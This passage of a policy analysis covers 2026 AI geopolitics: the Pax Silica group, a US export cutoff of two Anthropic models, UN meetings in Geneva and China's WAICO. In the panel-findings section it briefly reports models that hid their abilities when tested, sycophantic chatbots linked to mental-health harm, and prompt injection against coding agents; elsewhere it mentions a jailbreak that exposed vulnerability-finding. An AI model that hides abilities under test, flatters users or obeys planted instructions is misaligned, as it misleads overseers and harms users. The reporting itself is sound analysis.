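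Critics of Pax Silica mostly say it lacks substance. Besides the missing roadmap, people at the FCAI dialogue criticized the funding as small for the group's ambitions, though they expected more CHIPS Act money to follow. Other objections Bean lists are that the group is nonbinding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence is especially odd because the country belongs to the G7 and has a frontier developer, Cohere, that joined the discussions in Évian.

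Bean accepts much of this and still considers Pax Silica the "best-placed plurilateral initiative" for advancing American technological leadership, a goal that both US parties share. He argues that no nation can secure minerals, chips, networks and energy by itself, and that a loose set of bilateral deals lets Washington use what each partner has. But he concedes that there are few tangible results so far, and by the group's first anniversary in December 2026 he wants to see investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals, construction at specific sites or lines in the US budget. He warns that partners may turn to less secure alternatives if they see no clear benefits.

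This is a defense of what the group could become, but critics are largely right about what it had done by the summer. A planned fund with SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates might eventually address the complaint about money, but Bean was still waiting for its first successes.

### How the Commerce Department cut off foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model.

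The order had no exception for allies. It applied to foreign governments, companies and individuals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time.

Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with a jailbreak and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defenses. Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It called the jailbreak narrow and argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

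Later tests gave Anthropic a stronger argument. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If so, the order denied allies a capability they could have got from a Chinese supplier. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, and its result covers only those vulnerabilities. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5 might have exposed abilities that no rival offered.

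China does appear in the legal reasoning. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The firm finds a factual basis for concern about these services, given the models' reported offensive abilities, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a license for all foreigners worldwide.

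The letter also departed from Commerce's earlier advice on remote access. When people use Fable 5 over the internet, the model stays on a server. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such use is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

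The episode is an awkward measure of the US-China divide. It was one of the sharpest American restrictions on AI technology that summer, but it applied equally to an Indian ministry, a British bank and a buyer in Shanghai.

### What India asked for and what it heard

The models were still offline when delegations arrived in Washington. India, which had signed the Declaration in February, raised the matter directly in bilateral talks with Helberg. According to Patel, the Indian officials wanted more predictable access. They worried that a sudden export restriction or change of policy could disrupt systems that public services depended on.

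S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said afterwards that the Americans had assured India that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off", according to the Deccan Chronicle article *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. He also said that Washington was looking at a way to review some models internally before their release.

The promise covers only technology that a country has already received, so the United States could still delay a new model or never release it abroad. Krishnan gave it orally, as his account of what the other side had said, and neither the Declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement contains anything as firm. When he spoke on 25 June, Washington had already cut off Fable 5's foreign users. India doesn't seem to have relied on the assurance alone. In the same conversation, Krishnan said countries need at least three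 or four trusted sources for important technologies.

American officials didn't treat the order as a contradiction. Helberg did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic. A State Department representative told the newspaper that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica is built on that understanding. A partner could accept this principle and still want to know in advance which models it would apply to.

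### How access came back

The first relief came on 26 June, the summit's second day, when a letter from Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were US companies and institutions, more than 100 of them according to Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but not the foreign delegations at the summit. The Pax Silica Declaration, by contrast, uses "trusted partners" to refer to other countries.

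On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, after foreign users had been without it for almost three weeks. Mythos 5 took longer to reach them because on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for Glasswing's international members.

Anthropic had made concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though the filter also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. It also agreed to look for security risks proactively, to work with the government on how it releases future models, and to report malicious use. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

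Commerce kept the power it had claimed and can restore the license requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, as Baran (2026) notes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Frenkel and Swanson quote the same letter, in which Lutnick "reserves the right to reevaluate" his decisions. The American government put in writing that access could be cut off five days after Krishnan described an assurance that it would not be.

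The State Department might not have been able to settle the matter anyway. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee at a July hearing that the order had not gone through a review by other agencies and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in reviewing ordinary export licenses, but S&P Global (2026) reported that a letter of this type doesn't require their formal approval. The officials recruiting partners for Pax Silica therefore had no formal say in a decision that affected all of those partners.

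### Did the cutoff damage the American offer?

Several American commentators thought so at once. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order made the strategy behind the government's AI export program look irrelevant to those in charge. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the likely lesson for foreign governments as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, stressed the lack of notice and published criteria. It argued that the United States had signaled that it could cut off access at any time without having to disclose its reasons.

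Kerry (2026) develops this argument most fully in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, published six weeks before the briefing he co-wrote. He compares the order with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting secretary of commerce. After learning that US intelligence was collecting foreigners' email, European customers looked for alternatives to American companies. The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive arrangements for sending data to the United States. Kerry expects the embargo to feed the same suspicion and quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, who called it "another wake-up call".

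His figures are weaker evidence than he suggests. Some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give them more control over the technology, but so many projects can't have started in the three weeks before he wrote. The comparison with Snowden also has limits, because that surveillance was secret and had no obvious end date, while this order was public and the government withdrew it.

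Governments' actions in June suggest otherwise. The EU, Virkkunen's own institution, signed the Pax Silica Declaration along with Germany and eight other newcomers within two weeks of the order, while it was still in force. This is only weak evidence that they had forgiven Washington, because the EU was preparing to join before the cutoff and signing committed it to very little. But it does show that an interruption in access did not stop them from joining.

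Companies' purchases would be a better test. At the FCAI dialogue, speakers said that several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or afford, or were mixing the two. They gave no figures, and price alone could explain some of the switching. But if supply from the United States becomes unpredictable, companies have an obvious reason to keep an open-weight Chinese model as a backup.

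### What allies can expect under the new American rules

Trump had signed two documents on AI in the week before the models came out, and neither gives foreign partners much to rely on. The first was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then volunteer to give the federal government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

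The text doesn't mention foreign governments or companies. Its stated purposes for early access are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and its examples of infrastructure are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Nothing prevents the government from selecting a hospital network in Japan or a bank in Germany, but allies have no right to request access. They should probably expect to get access third, after the US government and the American organizations it selects.

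Lutnick's letter was legally consistent with the order issued ten days earlier, even though the order rules out mandatory licensing. That clause covers only powers that might come from the order's section on frontier models, and Lutnick used export control law. In practice, the letter puts a threat behind the order's voluntary procedure. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow it. A foreign customer could lose access because of a dispute between Washington and a developer that doesn't involve the customer.

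The second document, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is dated 5 June. The White House addressed it to the heads of the security departments and agencies, including the secretary of state but not the secretary of commerce. It covers the American government's own use of AI, and its aim, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is to put the most advanced systems "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". It affects allies indirectly, through their suppliers. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Tanner and colleagues explain that such acts include limiting how the government uses the companies' products. Anthropic was already on a Pentagon blacklist when the export order arrived. An ally that builds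 on Anthropic's models depends on a company that the American government has at different times refused to buy from and forbidden to sell abroad.

Before Fable 5 launched, the British government's AI Security Institute helped test the model's safeguards, along with the US government and private groups. At least one Pax Silica founder, Britain, therefore had early access to the model. That access came through cooperation with Anthropic, and the executive order does not entitle Britain to early access to future models.

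## The UN meetings in Geneva

The UN includes both China and the United States, so its meetings in Geneva in July 2026 are a better place to compare the two than the G7 or Pax Silica, which don't have China as a member. Less than two weeks after the Pax Silica summit, officials of both countries addressed the UN Global Dialogue under the same three-minute limit. The Dialogue opened what IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, calls Geneva Digital Week. The UN scientific panel presented its report on the first morning, and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, opened its AI for Good summit a day later.

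### A forum for discussion

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended setting up a scientific panel on AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 79/325, creating both the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which builds on the compact. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, so no country, including the United States, insisted on a vote.

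Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the Dialogue's mandate, under which governments and others are to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". They are also supposed to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to narrow digital divides. Nothing in this wording lets them write binding rules. The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres acknowledged before using his speech to call for a ban on "killer robots".

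Sessions are annual and last up to two days, alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The organizers of the first one divided the discussion into four themes:

- the opportunities of AI and its social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
- the AI divide between countries, and how capacity-building and digital access could narrow it
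- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight of AI systems

All 193 UN member states could attend the dialogue in Geneva, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is fewer than the 193 that Tanner and colleagues say took part, but still far more than at any other meeting of the summer. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

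The government sessions had so many speakers that there was little dialogue. Ministers read statements one after another, and the organizers switched off the microphone when a speaker's time ran out. They cut off both the foreign minister of the Republic of Congo and the American representative before they had finished.

According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. He also proposed a child safety pledge that would require companies to test any system children can reach, with independent oversight; prevent their systems from generating sexual images of children; and connect a child in distress with a human being. For developing countries, he promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable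 computing power. He can't impose any of this, because companies would have to accept the pledge and donors would have to finance the fund.

### What governments wanted from the Dialogue

The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had been consulting since January, IT-Online reported. They received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

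Rankings like these depend on who answers. Most UN members are developing countries, and if each government's answer counts once, Lesotho has as much weight as the United States. Organizations that write to the UN about AI governance are probably more worried about AI than the average person.

The two priorities also overlap, because a government without engineers or computing power can pass a safety law but can't check whether a company obeys it. Maria Ressa, one of the scientific panel's co-chairs, told ministers that most of their countries can't yet test or audit AI systems, or govern them on their own terms. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", which seems reasonable if compliance does follow.

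### The American and Chinese statements

China sent its minister of industry and information technology, who spoke on 6 July. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States on 7 July. Her statement is in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Speech recognition software produced both transcripts and garbled some names, so they are more reliable for the speakers' points than for their exact wording.

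| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of speaker | Senior adviser | Minister |
| Main aim | Widespread adoption that benefits citizens and preserves their liberty | An equal right for every country to develop AI and benefit from it |
| Role of the UN | Not mentioned | The main channel for global AI governance |
| Handling of risk | Voluntary cooperation between government and industry | A balance of development and safety, ethics reviews, and standards based on broad consensus |
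| Technology for others | The full American AI stack, for partner countries | Open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen |
| Help for developing countries | Development as a hoped-for result of spreading the stack | Capacity-building projects, especially in the Global South |

The clearest disagreement was about the UN. The Chinese minister said that China had consistently supported the organization's leading role. Strickland didn't discuss it at all, which was mild compared with earlier American statements. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who runs her office, had told a UN debate that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Axios, 2025). Five months later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that too many forums, including the Dialogue, had "a general atmosphere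 of fear". In July his office sent Strickland to speak at the Dialogue, and she attacked neither it nor China.

The choice of speakers suggests the opposite. A deputy foreign minister spoke for China at the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the resolution behind it a significant step forward. China then sent a full minister to Geneva, while the United States, represented by Kratsios in 2025, sent an adviser from his staff. The comparison is loose because Kratsios had spoken at a Security Council debate, where the United States has a permanent seat and a veto, but the American delegation was clearly not in Geneva to lead.

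Strickland argued that companies know the state and direction of AI development and governments don't, so voluntary cooperation is the only approach to AI security agile enough to keep up without stifling innovation. Governments do depend on what developers tell them. But a government that doesn't know what is happening inside a company also can't tell when the company is wrong, which is an argument for requiring disclosure. The US government had not relied on voluntary cooperation in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

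The Chinese minister was vaguer. He spoke of a balance between development and safety, which could describe almost any policy. Neither he nor Strickland proposed a specific limit on frontier models.

Strickland and the Chinese minister were most alike in offering their countries' technology to other countries and describing this as sharing the benefits of AI. Strickland wanted to spread the full stack across "partner countries". The Chinese minister called open-source AI a shared asset for all humanity and said that Chinese models had lowered the cost of adoption. Each was recommending what their own country's companies already supply. A developing country might reasonably prefer the Chinese terms, because it could download a model without being anyone's partner, but it would still need chips to run one.

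China and its allies also objected to American restrictions without naming the United States. Zambia's ambassador spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, through which China says it will support other countries. She urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that violate international law and asked for stable global supply chains. That month China's ambassador, Jia Guide, defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being coerced into taking sides, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fable 5 had come back online for foreign users less than a week before the Dialogue opened, so delegates probably had a recent example of such restrictions in mind.

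The American approach also had supporters. El Salvador's vice president told the Dialogue that his country had joined Pax Silica and signed the AI Opportunity statement, citing both as evidence of its commitment to open, responsible governance. He evidently saw no conflict between these steps and El Salvador's role as co-chair of a UN process that Washington disliked.

The Chinese minister ended his speech by inviting everyone to Shanghai. He didn't mention WAICO, although 29 countries would sign its founding agreement there within two weeks and WAICO also professes support for the UN.

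### Europe's position and the co-chairs' summary

Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, spoke for the EU and its member states. He described the EU's risk-based law, which he said intervenes only when a risk is too high or unacceptable. He wanted facts and evidence to guide governance, so he attached particular importance to the scientific panel. He promoted growth as much as regulation, talking at length about European supercomputers and an "AI-first approach". Tanner and colleagues report that the EU warned against a race to the bottom, but the United Nations transcript of Viola's speech contains no such warning.

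Viola agreed with China about the value of the UN and with the United States about adoption, but he differed from both in emphasizing binding law and international human rights. Other Europeans went further, including Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, who said governments must be prepared to make binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. Strickland's statement rules that out. At the UN, then, the United States disagreed with its European allies at least as much as with China.

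After the meeting, the co-chairs published a summary listing four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces them:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
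3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for working together.

No government had to endorse this list. It reflects the governments' priorities more than those of the other groups consulted, since two of the four points are largely about capacity and none is specifically about the safety of frontier models. The point about the UN is carefully worded and describes it as a platform for convening people. That is a much smaller role than the main channel for governing AI, which China wanted the UN to be, and even a skeptical American administration could probably accept it.

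### How the United States and China voted on the panel

Resolution 79/325 also provided for the UN scientific panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed those 40 to three-year terms in February 2026.

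The Assembly could have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia, and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine supported the panel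 but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

This vote is some of the better evidence that the divide is "widening", because it can be compared with an earlier US position. In August 2025 the United States let the resolution creating the panel pass by consensus, but six months later it voted against the panel's proposed members. China supported the panel throughout, so the gap grew because the United States changed its position, moving away from Britain, Germany and Japan as well as China. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month as the vote, so the American objection was to the UN's role rather than to signing anything alongside China.

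### What the panel found

Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Canadian research institute Mila. The panel's members come from 37 countries, according to Mila. They wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about six weeks, and they plan a fuller report for 2027.

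UN News (2026) reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the combined computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. All other countries together had about 10%. An AI supercomputer is a large installation of specialized chips that work together to train or run AI models.

The word "known" matters because companies own most of these machines and don't have to disclose them. If Chinese companies hide more of theirs than American companies do, China's real share is higher. The panel's figures probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), a study of 500 such machines that discusses the gaps in its coverage. If they do, they were more than a year old when delegates heard them.

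China looks stronger when measured by the number of notable AI models it produces. American institutions produced 59 in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to Onmanorama (2026). China therefore produced about a third of the models with 15% of the measured computing power. This doesn't prove that Chinese developers are more efficient, because "notable" is a matter of judgment and a small specialized model counts the same as a huge general one. But it suggests that the American lead in models is smaller than the five-to-one American lead in hardware.

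The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power and 88% of the notable models. On both measures, the gap between them and all other countries is larger than the gap between the two. Saudi Arabia's technology minister complained about this concentration to the Dialogue, asking whether more than 190 member states could accept such a future.

The panel also tried to measure how fast AI is improving. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, usually measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, is doubling every four to seven months. If agents can do one-hour tasks today, in a year they could do eight-hour tasks at the faster rate, or tasks of a little over three hours at the slower rate.

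Methods for controlling AI are not keeping up with its development. Bengio told the Dialogue that there is not yet a known technical way to guarantee that an AI system will follow instructions or obey the law. Some models recognized that they were being tested and hid their abilities. The working group on security found studies in which attacks on coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time. In one such attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them.

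In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexualized deepfakes. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into insecticides. The panel also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

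The panel also found benefits, mostly from systems built for a particular purpose. AI helped screen 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and similar tools monitor food supplies in more than 90 countries. The Indian program worked because an existing health service could treat the people identified by the screening. The panel did not predict mass unemployment. Some American data show a relative decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

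The panel defines the AI divide as a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in access to it. By that definition, neither offer in Geneva would close the divide. A country that buys the American stack can use AI but still depends on the seller. One that downloads a Chinese model can adapt it more freely if it has the engineers and computing power.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

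Two days after the presentation, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique in Tech Policy Press, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the panel left open how it understands its independence, how it secures it, and how it can demonstrate it to others. They consider this more fundamental than any argument about the findings, since the panel's value comes from its independence.

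In February Britain's representative had already urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and dealing with disagreements. During the negotiations over the panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more say in nominations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Wealthier countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Protecting the panel from technology companies was less controversial.

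The presentation showed why people might want more reassurance. Ressa told company representatives that industry also has members on the panel. Song Haitao, the Chinese member who presented the findings on governance and reliability, cited China's cooperation with the UN as an example of how to empower developing countries and praised open-source AI as a great opportunity for them. His views were close to what the Chinese minister said later that day, though they may be correct, and many members from other countries would agree with him about open models.

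The panel doesn't appear to have replied to the critique directly, and its co-chairs' earlier statements are the closest thing to an answer. Ressa told the Dialogue that the members "answered to no government and no organization" and that every finding needed a consensus of all 40. The co-chairs also declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize their work.

Requiring consensus helps prevent exaggeration, since anyone promoting one government's or company's favorite claim would have to convince 39 other people. But it also lets a determined minority keep out an unwelcome finding. Ressa seemed to recognize this when she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Avoiding recommendations also does not help readers find out who drafted a passage or whether that person had a conflict of interest.

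Tucker and colleagues therefore make the stronger argument on procedure. The panel's schedule makes the problem worse. Its climate equivalent, the IPCC, takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports, which leaves time for many outsiders to review the drafts. The AI panel must report every year because the technology changes so quickly, so it can't copy that process. But it could publish its rules and its members' interests.

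### Company leaders at AI for Good

The ITU's AI for Good summit ran from 7 to 10 July and overlapped with the Dialogue's second day. The ITU organizes the summit with about 50 other UN bodies and the Swiss government. This year's program included the security of AI agents, deepfakes, energy demand and testing methods.

Its main new body was the AI for Good Global Commission, which President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, had launched on 2 July. The commission has about 44 members, including the governments of Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Singapore and Togo, and executives such as Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Aidan Gomez of Cohere. It first met on 8 July and made it a priority to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

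The ITU based the commission on one it already runs with UNESCO to promote broadband. Such a body can draw attention to a problem and raise money for it, but it has no authority over its members. Companies that sell chips, cloud services and models are also comfortable talking about connecting people to the internet, which lets them avoid harder questions about their own conduct.

All the executives Tanner and colleagues name work for American companies, except Gomez, whose company is Canadian. The American government kept its distance from the UN's work on AI while the heads of the country's largest technology companies joined a UN commission. The American presence in Geneva therefore went beyond Strickland's three minutes.

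### Why shared tests matter

On 8 July AI for Good also held a workshop on testing, which built on work by one of the ITU's standards groups. At the summit, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an "International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems" and invited organizations around the world to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models. The academy is a research institute under the ministry whose head had spoken two days earlier.

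An evaluation is a set of tasks with rules for running and scoring them, and the rules can matter as much as the tasks. Suppose laboratories in two countries give the same model the same 100 hacking problems. The first allows a single attempt at each problem, and the model solves 30. The second allows ten attempts and gives the model better software tools, and it solves 60. If both governments restrict any model that scores over 50, the model is restricted only in the second country. Officials who compared the two scores might also wrongly conclude that the laboratories had tested different models.

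Shared methods would prevent some of these misunderstandings, help governments that can't afford their own laboratories, and save companies from repeating similar tests in each market. Guterres told the Dialogue that a patchwork of incompatible rules "raises costs, divides the world and protects no one". The general idea had broad support. Singapore's minister described work with two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on a common method for testing generative AI, and the Group of Friends asked countries to share risk assessment tools and safety test data.

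Sharing tests has drawbacks, however. The panel's working group on AI science warned that models memorize test answers that appear in their training data, so a widely shared test can soon become useless. Some tests are too dangerous to share, because a good set of questions about building a biological weapon would show a weapon-maker what they need to know. Governments may also not want a rival to learn which abilities they are looking for. Under Trump's June order, the process for designating "covered frontier models" is classified, and the United States is very unlikely to share it with a Chinese academy.

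The United States evaluates AI models separately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The June order gives NIST only a consultative role in the new access scheme, and Tanner and colleagues can't tell whether the scheme will be connected to the center's testing. At Évian, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had asked for a standards body under American leadership, whereas the Chinese academy was offering an international system whose rules a Chinese institution would have helped write.

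Whoever writes a widely used test has some power over developers, who work to improve the scores that customers and regulators look at. This gives both countries a reason to compete. But the Chinese initiative is weak evidence of rivalry so far, because it is an open invitation and Tanner and colleagues don't report who has accepted it. If American laboratories took part, the initiative would be an example of cooperation.

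### Standards for AI agents

Participants in the FCAI dialogue thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. The only reason the published summary gives is the general distrust between the two countries, but there may also be technical ones.

An AI agent that books a business trip may have to deal with an airline's agent, a bank and a hotel's website. Each of them needs to check whom the agent represents, what it is allowed to do and how much it can spend. If something goes wrong, an investigator needs a record of which agent did what. Standards can specify how to handle all of this, but agents that follow different standards may be unable to work together.

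Both countries have an incentive to set the standard for identifying agents first. Once banks and airlines have adopted one, switching is expensive, and the companies that designed it have an advantage. Security concerns make compromise harder. A Chinese bank might not trust credentials issued by an American company, and an American bank might not trust Chinese ones, particularly if either government could order the issuer to withdraw them. The episode with Fable 5 made such an order seem plausible.

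The panel's working group on AI science found no established frameworks for monitoring how agents use other software, and said people can't reliably trace the agents' decisions afterwards. The working group on security wanted governments and companies to develop standards together and quickly, rather than through national or corporate competition. Thailand's minister worried about countries caught in between and warned that fragmented rules would fragment trust. He offered Thailand as a place to test common approaches.

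None of this shows that a split has happened, and companies that want to sell abroad have good commercial reasons to make their agents compatible. Europe is also setting standards. The European committee whose work will support the EU's AI Act had its first standard approved, which some participants counted among the summer's successes. A company could end up facing American, Chinese and European requirements at once.

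### The General Assembly and the Dialogue's future

FCAI participants doubted that the General Assembly session in September would produce anything substantive unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models or how to report risks to the financial system. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. Others said the coming change of leadership at the UN added to the uncertainty.

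The United Nations record of its Dialogue lists no Assembly decision in September. The US and Chinese governments did agree that month to begin the US-China AI Dialogue, but they did so outside the UN. The next formal step in the UN process came on 16 October, when the president of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the next session. As a founding member of Pax Silica, South Korea is a close American partner.

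That session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. As participants in the FCAI dialogue noted, it is also the last one under the Dialogue's current mandate, while the panel's members serve until February 2029. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told delegates in July that one or two rounds would not be enough. Supporters will need a new decision from the Assembly to hold a third, and the United States will have to choose between letting it pass, as it did in August 2025, and calling another vote.

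## The Shanghai conference and China's new AI organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened and nine days after the UN Global Dialogue closed in Geneva. Of China's moves that summer, this one best fits the word "widening", because a year earlier China was only about to propose such an organization. How much it adds to the divide depends on what the members agreed to do, and on whether China is excluding the United States or the United States is choosing not to join.

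### From a proposal to a treaty

The idea grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi Jinping put forward in 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, identifies two of those principles as the groundwork for WAICO: countries should respect national sovereignty when they deploy AI, and they should develop AI as a global public good within the UN framework. The initiative didn't create an institution to pursue either aim.

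Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in his keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, but left most of its design open. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese foreign ministry said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, and that any willing government could join. The conference also issued an action plan on global AI governance. Just Security considered the plan useful mainly as a sign of where Chinese policy was heading, partly because the conference had issued it rather than the government.

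Xi took up the proposal himself at the APEC leaders' meeting in South Korea that autumn, on 1 November 2025 according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The proposal also gained momentum from an event on AI capacity-building that China and Zambia held at UN headquarters in New York, according to the business publication Caixin Global. By 17 June 2026 officials in Beijing were telling reporters that preparations had sped up. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the plan as a response to "the call of the Global South".

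The 29 countries signed the treaty ten days short of a year after Li's speech, which is quick for so many governments. They may have moved this fast partly because the agreement requires so little of them.

### What the founding agreement provides

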